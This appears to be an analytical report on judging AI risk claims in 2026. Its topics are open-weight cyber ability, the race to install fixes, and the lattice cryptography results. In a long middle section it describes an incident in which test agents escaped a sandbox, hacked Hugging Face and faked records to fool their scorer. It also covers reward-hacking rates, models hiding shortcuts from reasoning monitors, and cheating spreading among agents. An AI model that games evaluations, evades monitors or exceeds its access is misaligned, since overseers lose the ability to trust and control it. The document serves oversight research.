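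How remarkable this "first" is depends on the definition. Anthropic had already reported in September that an autonomous attack method it documented in November 2025 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Requiring no human intervention at any point is a stricter test, and passing it is better evidence of the ability to carry out attacks than any score on ExploitGym. However, the known targets were mainly French media, entertainment and education websites. Otto and Riley both reported that the system leaves obvious traces, which makes it easier to detect. It also works from published fixes, so it has little to use against a site that installs them promptly.

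### How long a developer's safeguards last

Both attacks used models that the attackers could run without a developer's permission, and exploit_agent also used closed models. Access therefore needs its own indicator, usually the lag of open-weight models, which is the time they take to match the best closed models. An analyst calculates the lag by finding the first closed model that scored as well as an open-weight model on a test and counting the months between their release dates.

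*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), shows that how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier depends on the test. On short hacking tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a long attack through a simulated company network, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier, in November 2025. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* put GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where the lag has ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 months.

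| Measured by | Test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Index of cyber tests | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Index of general ability | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Index of general ability | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |

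The October figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and the May figure from Epoch AI's own index of general ability.

Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months for cyber is consistent with the 3.4 months for general ability, because the two figures describe different models at different dates, and a model can be closer to the best in general ability than in hacking. Closed models also made an unusually large advance in cyber ability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from no later than about April, so it may not have matched that advance. AISI warned that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would match the advance.

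The measured lag also depends on whether a test's questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found a lag of 8 to 10 months on those with private questions and 4 to 6 months on those with public ones. Public questions can leak into training data, so public tests may understate the lag.

A lag in months does not measure the gap in ability. Suppose the best closed model scores 50 in March and a new one scores 80 in April. An open-weight model that scores 50 in October is seven months behind, and so is a far more capable one that scores 80 in November.

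The lag can show when a closed model's safeguards stop preventing access to a given level of ability. Safeguards can work well on a developer's own servers, as GPT-5.5's did on ExploitGym, but they don't help once people can download an equally capable model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that SaferAI gave it.

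On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated Critical for cyber. If downloadable models remain six to seven months behind in cyber ability, anyone will be able to download a model with similar hacking ability in March or April 2027. The 3.4-month lag for general ability would put that date in mid-December 2026. The later date is the better estimate because it comes from cyber tests, but developers might take longer than that to match Astra.

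Restricting closed models is useful even if open-weight models catch up six months later, provided defenders use the better model in that time to find and fix flaws. AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* is right that restrictions only provide a delay, but it goes too far in arguing that progress in open-weight models makes them pointless. Attackers may not wait for open-weight models to catch up, because a weaker model is often good enough and can be very cheap. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

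### Which side gains

Defenders and attackers both have to find a flaw before they can fix or exploit it. Patrick Garrity, who wrote VulnCheck's analysis, thought that giving defenders advanced models would, for now, help them more than attackers. Google uses AI tools to find and repair software flaws before anyone exploits them. A flaw that a developer removes before releasing the software is never counted, so the counts miss part of the defenders' success.

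A security fix protects only the people who install it, but publishing it reveals the flaw to everyone, including attackers. Epoch AI demonstrated this in October with Firefox. GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Fixing flaws faster can therefore help attackers if installation does not speed up too.

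Suppose, for illustration, that half of the remaining unprotected systems install a fix every ten days. If the first attack comes 20 days after the fix is released, 25 percent of systems are still exposed. If AI shortens that to four days, 76 percent are exposed. Installing fixes twice as fast would cut the figure only to 57 percent, and returning to 25 percent would require installing them five times as fast.

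Four days is a realistic estimate of how long defenders have between the disclosure of a flaw and the first attacks that follow. The PaperCut campaign began four days after the company's warning, and Google saw attackers exploit an AI-found flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software within four days of disclosure. CISA now recommends installing the most urgent fixes within three days. An organisation that did so would have been ready for the PaperCut campaign, but not for the attacks that had exploited the flaws before the warning.

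There is less evidence on defence than on attack, partly because researchers have measured defence less. GreyNoise pointed out that most public cyber tests cover offensive tasks, and it has started testing 46 models on defensive work such as investigating attacks. Until such tests have a longer record, published hacking scores could rise while defence improves as much or more without anyone having measured it.

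Better data on outcomes could show whether attackers or defenders are gaining. One useful series would track each month's new flaws for a fixed period, such as 90 days, and count how many of them attackers used in that time. This would avoid comparing old flaws with new disclosures. Another would record the share of vulnerable systems that still lacked the fix when the first attack came. If defenders are gaining, that share should fall, along with the number of zero-days and the number of victims per exploited flaw. If disclosures rise while all of these measures stay flat or fall, AI is mostly helping people repair software.

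The existing data on zero-days are mixed. VulnCheck found that attackers had used 29 percent of exploited flaws on or before the day of disclosure in 2025 and 23 percent in early 2026, a drop that favours defenders. Google's 22 zero-days in August, however, favour attackers.

VulnCheck's next count should help, because it will include August and the autumn. Its 2025 total averages 442 exploited flaws per half-year. If the count for the second half of 2026 is about 500, despite more than 10,000 disclosures a month, the sceptics' case will be considerably stronger. A count of about 750 would match the 70 percent growth that Google measured, and would be hard to explain by differences in how the two organisations count.

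## Judge signs that an AI system has escaped control

An AI system's escape from control is harder to recognise than the PaperCut attack because nobody wants it to happen. An agent found somewhere it shouldn't be may have followed a careless instruction, used access that somebody forgot to close, or pursued its goal by means its operators had ruled out. All three tend to appear in headlines as "rogue AI".

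Reports that an AI system has escaped control often fail to separate the model's ability to get past its limits, its tendency to try, and the consequences when it succeeds. Testers measure ability by telling a model to break into a system or out of one. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successful attacks on a simulated network show ability, but they don't measure tendency, because the testers had asked for them. To measure tendency, testers give a model ordinary work and count how often it breaks the rules unasked. The consequences depend largely on what the model can access. A mediocre model with a bank's passwords could do a great deal of harm, while a capable model that often breaks rules may do none if it runs on a disconnected computer.

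### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an unusually automated attack had hit its systems. Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible and had gone to the police. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer worried about its data. On 19 July an alert went off inside OpenAI, and on 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the company's AI agents had stored. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had carried out the attack.

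OpenAI had been running the models on ExploitGym, the hacking test, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the company had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test. The models got out through an internal service that supplied them with software.

According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials and some internal data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. The intrusion was serious, but the known harm falls far short of any definition of catastrophe.

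The first accounts left out much of the detail. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), published three days after OpenAI's announcement, several experts complained that they couldn't judge the severity without it. Much of it came in August, from OpenAI and from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an outside investigation by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

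| Question | Public knowledge in July | Findings in August |
|---|---|---|
| What were the agents after? | The answers to the test | Mainly how the scoring worked, so that they could disguise their cheating |
| How many took part? | Unknown | About 1,200 exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack |
| How long did it last? | "A weekend" | Agents were leaving each other messages by May, and were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July |
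| Which models were they? | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model | About 95 percent ran on an unreleased research model and 5 percent on Sol |
| What had OpenAI told them to do? | Unknown | To attack each target through one specified flaw and no other route |

The finding about the agents' motive changed the story most. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. But they expected the scoring system to read the records of their work and fail them for cheating, so they broke into Hugging Face to find out how to fool that system. In late July, Fortune (2026) had still suggested that the models may not have regarded their search for answers as cheating.

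The agents were wrong about the scoring. OpenAI wasn't checking the records, so they could have gotten a perfect score by submitting the answers they already had. OpenAI's own report, published the same day, still described them as looking for solutions. On either account, the agents were apparently trying to get a better test score.

The August findings also warrant some caution. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment, and read about 1,300 records with the agents' reasoning intact. There was far too much material for three people to analyse, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report also left out the exact prompt.

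### Loss of control or poor security

Observers told Booth that this was the first real case of AI loss of control. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, asked what to expect from much more powerful models if nobody could contain this one. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former contractor at OpenAI, blamed the test environment. She called sandboxes, the software enclosures where companies test models, "notoriously insecure", and said that a sandbox connected to a download service was never sealed. Nuclear plants, by comparison, often physically disconnect high-risk systems from the internet.

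Several facts support Hobbhahn's reading. Nobody asked the agents to leave the test, and their instructions ruled out the methods they used. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined it because they thought it would help the group. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI rebuilt the software service and closed the routes that agents had been using, but by 8 July agents had reached the internet through it again.

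Khlaaf's reading has at least as much support. OpenAI let the rebuilt service keep its connection to the outside. Around 26 May, its staff had seen agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company did not monitor models under evaluation by default. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

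Poor security explains why the attempt succeeded, but not why hundreds of agents tried. Hobbhahn himself described the incident as a wake-up call about both security at AI companies and loss of control.

OpenAI traced the attempt partly to training, which had rewarded some agents for getting around obstacles in unintended ways. This behaviour became more common as training went on, and impossible tasks made it worse. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

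The remedy depends on which explanation gets more weight. Disconnecting the test environment would fix poor isolation in tests, but companies sell agents to work on live systems, where the agents need access to be useful. For those uses, the tendency to attack outside systems has to fall. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its standard product instructions and software cut this tendency more than a hundredfold during ExploitGym. If that holds up, the July behaviour is a poor guide to how often OpenAI's products would do the same, though some attempts would remain.

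### Grading an incident

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* grades 44 such cases on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it did to hide this. A fuller assessment needs a few more questions. The table has six proposed questions, each with three grades, and scores the July incident on them.

| Question | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone prompt it? | A person told the model to break its limits | Nobody did, but the set-up encouraged it | It happened during ordinary work | 2 |
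| Does it recur? | In one model | In several models from one developer | In models from several developers | 3 |
| Did the model conceal it? | It acted openly | It tried to deceive automatic checks | It tried to deceive the people in charge | 2 |
| How long did the operator take to notice? | Hours | Days | More than a week | 3 |
| Did it resist efforts to stop it? | It stopped when cut off | It got around repairs | It acted to prevent its own shutdown | 2 |
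| What did it damage? | Nothing outside the test | Real systems, in a limited way | Lives, or property on a huge scale | 2 |

The incident gets a 2 for prompting because OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test with impossible tasks and few safeguards. The same break-in by an agent doing someone's bookkeeping would be more alarming.

It gets a 3 for recurrence because Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, as Axios reported. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI models also attacked "real people and organizations" during the AI Security Institute's tests.

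Concealment is the hardest sign to grade. Wijk and colleagues studied agents' records and found that at least 20 percent of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the records, and about 7 percent had faked some of the output. The fakes they found were small experiments, and all the reasoning they saw was about fooling the automatic scorer rather than people. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the false output in at least 96 of the records it gave the investigators, unless the monitors use a separate log. Evidence that the agents had tried to mislead OpenAI's staff would raise the grade to 3.

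Hugging Face had locked OpenAI's agents out of its servers by 13 July, but OpenAI did not connect them to the break-in until 20 July, nine days after they first got in. The agents reacted mildly to losing access, with nothing resembling a fight against shutdown. One guessed that a service was overloaded and decided to wait, and another posted on the message board that a password no longer worked. The grade is 2 because agents had got around the repairs of early July, and because on 19 July a different unreleased model found keys left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access.

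Adding up the grades would be a mistake, because a 3 for damage could mean a catastrophe whatever the other grades are, while a 3 for recurrence may only mean that many models take minor shortcuts. A sensible rule is that a 2 for concealment, resistance or damage should lead to an outside investigation and a public report. The developer should halt work on a model that gets a 3 for concealment or resistance, because it can no longer rely on its own records or its ability to switch the model off.

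### How often models cheat

Only a small share of OpenAI's agents joined the attack. Seven hundred took part out of the tens of thousands launched, which is at most about 3.5 percent. Among agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, the figure was over 90 percent, so most agents joined once they had found others.

Incident lists can't supply such rates because nobody knows how many runs went without incident. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts, and an AI classifier rated 121 of them (3.4 percent) as severe. That figure is a share of complaints, not of all tasks agents perform, and the complaints are unverified.

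Tests with a fixed number of runs are better. Most measure reward hacking, in which a model meets a task's scoring criteria without doing what the task was meant to achieve. The security company Gray Swan began publishing reward hacking rates in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scores for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), and the score for Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

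| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Chance can't explain the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent, but the gap between Astra and Sol means little because Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario only five times. Faisal also wrote that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent of scenarios, but that would be 15.7 of the 25 scenarios. The figure is a share of runs, and a model can cheat in one run of a scenario and not in the next.

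Rates from different tests can't be compared directly. The AI Security Institute gave several models 475 runs each on hacking tasks, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan's 1.1 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol comes from a different test, so it doesn't show an improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute's three OpenAI rates are too close together to show a trend, and CyberScoop reports that the institute found no link between a model's capability and how often it cheated. Forkast reports that METR, using other tasks, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated before.

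### From cheating to catastrophe

Cawley (2026) states a common inference in a headline: *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Some evidence supports it. The Hugging Face attack was cheating on a test, taken much further than usual. InternetUA also describes an August 2026 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training later behaved badly in more serious ways.

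The inference has several weaknesses, though. "Cheating" covers very different acts. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it. That is bad work, and it could be dangerous in a hospital, but an agent can do it without planning to escape anyone's control. A model that cheats in small ways also may not commit sabotage. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, reported that Google's model occasionally tried to game its grading in training but did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though it may have recognised the tests.

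Even in July, the agents showed little sign of wanting power or survival for their own sake. Some gave up any chance of passing by ending their own runs to get information for the others. Agents pursuing a test score still broke into a company, so a catastrophe could happen without any desire for power. The cheating would have to lead to something far more dangerous, and nobody knows how often it would.

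A hypothetical example shows how much depends on that. Suppose a company's agents do a million tasks a day. At a cheating rate of 0.8 percent, they would cheat 8,000 times a day, and at 62.8 percent, 628,000 times. If one cheat in a million led to a serious break-in, there would be about three break-ins a year at the lower rate and 229 at the higher one. If one in a billion did, there would be one break-in about every 340 years at the lower rate and every four years at the higher one. Gray Swan's rates can be used to rank models, but not to determine which of these scenarios is closest to reality.

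A model with a low rate when tested alone might also do much worse among a thousand copies of itself. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that tested whether cheating spreads. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated before seeing anyone else's work, compared with 94 percent of those who had seen a teammate's accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent of agents still cheated. These results fit the message board, where almost everyone joined in.

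### How a penalty can spoil an indicator

Most of what investigators know about the agents' motives in July comes from their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI found the agents "highly explicit" there about trying to deceive. This makes written reasoning one of the best indicators of loss of control, although it is easy to make it unreliable.

In one training run, Google meant to penalize a model for taking shortcuts but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning too (Dragan and Popa, October 2026). The shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

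If both figures cover the same tasks, the model took about 55 shortcuts after the penalty for every 100 it took before. That is a 45 percent drop, smaller than the 61 percent drop in shortcuts it discussed in its reasoning, which fell from 89 to 35. The shortcuts it didn't discuss, which a reader of its reasoning would miss, nearly doubled from 11 to 20.

Clean reasoning also became weaker evidence of good behaviour. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the model took a shortcut on a task, and that its reasoning always looks clean when it didn't. Clean reasoning would have lowered that chance to about 1.2 percent before the penalty, but only to 3.9 percent after it. With a stronger penalty, the reasoning might look clean almost every time, whether or not the model took a shortcut.

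Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The same danger applies to any indicator that developers train against, including a public cheating score. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private partly for this reason. Another protection is to measure what the model does without relying on what it writes. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026), the tasks contain planted shortcuts, and software detects when a model uses one, so the count doesn't depend on a confession or on a human or AI judge. This method misses any shortcut that nobody thought to plant. But if a developer's monitors report less cheating while the model uses the planted shortcuts as often as before, the model has probably learned to hide its cheating.

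## Weigh company announcements and the replies to them

Google's account of its spoiled training run made the company look careless, which is one reason to believe it. Most announcements about AI risk are less embarrassing to the people who make them. Readers can judge how much checking a claim needs by asking what its source gains if people believe it. This won't tell them whether the claim is true, because people who benefit from being believed are sometimes right.

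### Who gains from a warning

A company that warns its technology could end civilisation is also telling customers how powerful it is. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, called this a possible "kind of salesmanship". At SMC Spain's briefing, Ramón López de Mántaras, who founded a Spanish AI research institute, argued that describing models in human terms exaggerates their abilities to investors and customers. He also saw this as "an attempt to shirk responsibility". A company looks less negligent if people believe its model went rogue than if they believe its staff left a route to the internet open.

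Warnings can also shape regulation. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and for evaluators with "employee-like access" to AI companies. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, noted that Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. A company with that much money can afford to comply with such rules more easily than a start-up can, so a sceptic may see them as a way to keep competitors out.

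That explanation doesn't fit everything in the essay. Amodei also wants to block the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and to limit the use of AI to build more capable AI. Those rules would restrict Anthropic and OpenAI long before they affected a start-up. But calling for a rule doesn't restrict a company until the rule becomes law. Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic itself will try 14 days, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

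Ball accepts that many of the people who issue warnings believe them. This is a reason not to call those people cynical, but it doesn't prove that the danger is real. Sincere people can be wrong, and a company can profit from publicising a sincere fear.

Security vendors have similar incentives. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a candidate for a future digital signature standard. Although no production system used HAWK, Entrust's *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026) told organisations that the ability to replace their encryption quickly was now "a foundational security requirement". That may be good advice, but Entrust sells products for managing encryption. Two of the withdrawn ransomware paper's authors also worked for a security company. Trail of Bits, another security firm, had much less to gain from its advice about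 a later Anthropic result, which was to "do nothing" for now.

A company's rival can have reasons both to promote and to play down claims about its models. In late November, Elon Musk repeated a rumour that an AI company had cracked RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods. His company SpaceX develops the Grok models, so he might gain if people thought Anthropic or OpenAI reckless, but he would lose if they thought a competitor's models were far ahead of his. Knowing his interests doesn't help much in judging the rumour. Investors' motives are clearer, because anyone who owns shares in an AI company gains when its models look powerful.

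Sceptics have interests too. At the same Spanish briefing, Senén Barro complained that governments had neglected public investment in AI research, and that the companies, not AI, were getting out of hand. If governments agreed, university researchers like him could expect more funding. That isn't a good reason to reject his argument, just as Anthropic's share price isn't a good reason to reject Amodei's.

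### Acts that would not pay if the claim were false

A costly signal is an act that would not be worth doing if the claim it supports were false. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973 to explain why employers might value a degree even if it taught students nothing useful.

When a company withholds a model it has called dangerous, the lost sales are evidence that it believes its own warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frightening announcement brings a company $50 million worth of publicity whether or not it is true. If the company only makes the announcement, it gains that amount even if the model is harmless. If it also withholds the model, it loses $200 million in sales, so withholding a harmless model leaves it $150 million worse off. But if releasing the model would have led to $500 million in lawsuits and lost customers, withholding it is the better choice.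 Withholding stops being evidence if it impresses investors so much that the company gains more than the $150 million.

This makes Anthropic's most recent delay hard to interpret. Amodei's essay also announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Nolan reports that the shares then rose roughly 7 percent. The rise may have had other causes, including rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking, but the delay evidently didn't frighten investors. Amodei is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. That probably costs the company more, though outsiders can't see what those employees do.

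In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but published only a version with about a twelfth of its parameters, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. Withholding the full model attracted a great deal of attention, and it cost OpenAI almost no revenue because the company did not yet sell access to its models. A developer with a harmless model could have done the same, so the decision was only weak evidence that GPT-2 was dangerous.

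Outsiders could test the small version immediately. In August, two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. When OpenAI released the original, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

**Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026.** Anthropic announced that this model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own, and limited access to selected organisations. This time the company gave up sales. But a company might also limit access to an expensive model because it is short of computing power, and working with large software makers was good publicity.

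The outside tests are better evidence than the restriction. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the AI Security Institute's simulated company attack, but GPT-5.5 came close to it on ExploitGym. The tests therefore gave more support to Anthropic's claim of a dangerous ability than to any suggestion that only Anthropic had it.

The HAWK result provided another check in July. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's estimate of the work needed to recover a secret key from the smallest version fell from 2^64 to 2^38 steps, a 67-million-fold reduction. Larger versions remained impractical to attack. Outsiders could test the method on fresh keys, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme 17 hours after the public disclosure. They had longer than that to check the attack, since they had known about it since June, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum. Their withdrawal still suggests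 the attack is real, because designers don't lightly abandon a scheme that has survived two rounds of expert review.

**GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026.** OpenAI shelved this model, which it had planned to release in October, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026), a Reuters story. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was worse than its predecessor at being honest about what it had done and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn’t quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

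This is a stronger signal than GPT-2's staged release. OpenAI gave up a product it was about to launch, and few customers want an assistant that misreports its own work. But OpenAI's loss was limited, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI also said that its future models would be even more capable.

Outsiders could confirm only that OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's low cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests is consistent with OpenAI having fixed the problem, but nobody outside the company could test GPT-6.1 Astra. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI's alignment tests can stop a release, but weak evidence of catastrophic danger, because a model can be too unreliable to sell and still be unable to cause a disaster.

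**Unreleased models.** On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

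The employees have mixed incentives, since many probably own shares that would lose value if training stopped but might rise on news of a very powerful model. Like Coxon's warning in September, the report is strong evidence of what insiders believe and weaker evidence that they are right. Outsiders couldn't examine the models or the tests. Within two weeks, though, both companies disclosed what their unreleased models had found in cryptography, so outsiders could at least confirm that the models existed and had remarkable abilities.

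### The lattice results of 30 November

The rumours began before there was anything to check. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes vague social media posts by AI company employees, then claims by researchers to have seen the findings. On Saturday 28 November, the Guardian reported that AI companies were holding back findings that could undermine the security of the whole internet. That weekend an Anthropic engineer shared a link to a statement by a new panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), before the panel published it.

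*Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) carried a headline that a German agency "Warns RSA May Have Been Cracked", but the agency had said only that it was reviewing such claims.

Late that day, Anthropic published four papers of results from an unreleased Claude model, about lattices rather than RSA. A lattice is a regular grid of points. Lattice cryptography protects secrets with problems such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position, which is extremely hard in hundreds of dimensions. It is the leading form of post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. NIST, the US standards agency, has based two of its standards on it, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures.

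Both standards are efficient because they use lattices with extra algebraic structure. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, a Trail of Bits guide, Ryan (2026) explains that the best practical attacks ignore this structure. Anthropic's model found a quantum attack that exploits the structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the new attack as asymptotic, meaning its advantage appears only as the problem becomes very large.

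If *n* is the size of each structured part and the number of parts stays fixed, the work grows roughly as *n* to the power of a multiple of log *n*. This quasi-polynomial growth is far slower than exponential growth, but such an attack can still be useless. As a simplified example with invented constants, suppose an old attack takes 2^*n* steps and a new one takes 2^(20 × (log₂ *n*)²).

| *n* | Old attack | New attack |
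|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 | 2^1,280 |
| 2,048 | 2^2,048 | 2^2,420 |
| 4,096 | 2^4,096 | 2^2,880 |

The new attack beats the ones researchers already knew only in the last row. In ML-KEM and ML-DSA, *n* is always 256, and the stronger versions add more parts instead of making each part larger. CIRG calculated that the new attack would need far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, to break even the weakest versions of the standards. The older attacks need much less computation, and they are impractical too.

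CIRG also noted that Anthropic had found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the extra structure. Other results in the papers strengthened the case for those simpler lattices. On 3 December, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards.

Anthropic's announcement was much closer to these assessments than the rumours were, though if anything it was too reassuring on one point. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic had tested the method and concluded that it could not become a real-world threat. But CIRG expected researchers to improve the attack soon and left open whether they could make it practical. Whether they can matters because ML-KEM already protects about 70 percent of the browser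 traffic that reaches Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, according to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

The papers changed little in practice. Ryan warned that users who rushed to replace their keys might make a mistake more dangerous than the attack. CIRG recommended using the highest security level an application can support, combining methods based on different mathematics, and developing more alternatives. It also advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older methods with far fewer resources than the new attack needs.

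### Why outsiders could judge it so quickly

Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, and CIRG published its assessment 14 days later, the day the papers came out. Referees can take months to check a long proof in a specialised field. Anthropic had also written its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step, so outsiders could start from a correct theorem and focus on whether it threatened real systems.

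Checking the proof in Lean couldn't settle that question, because the theorem describes how the work grows with *n*, while the danger to ML-KEM depends on the work needed at *n* = 256, which CIRG estimated with the help of AI models. The two weeks of early access also mattered. Few other claims about AI risk can be checked this way, because nobody can write a formal proof that a chatbot will help a novice in a laboratory or that a model will follow its operators' instructions.

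### The findings nobody published

On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA still told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately.

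On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These discoveries were separate from the lattice papers. The companies did not identify the affected systems or publish their methods.

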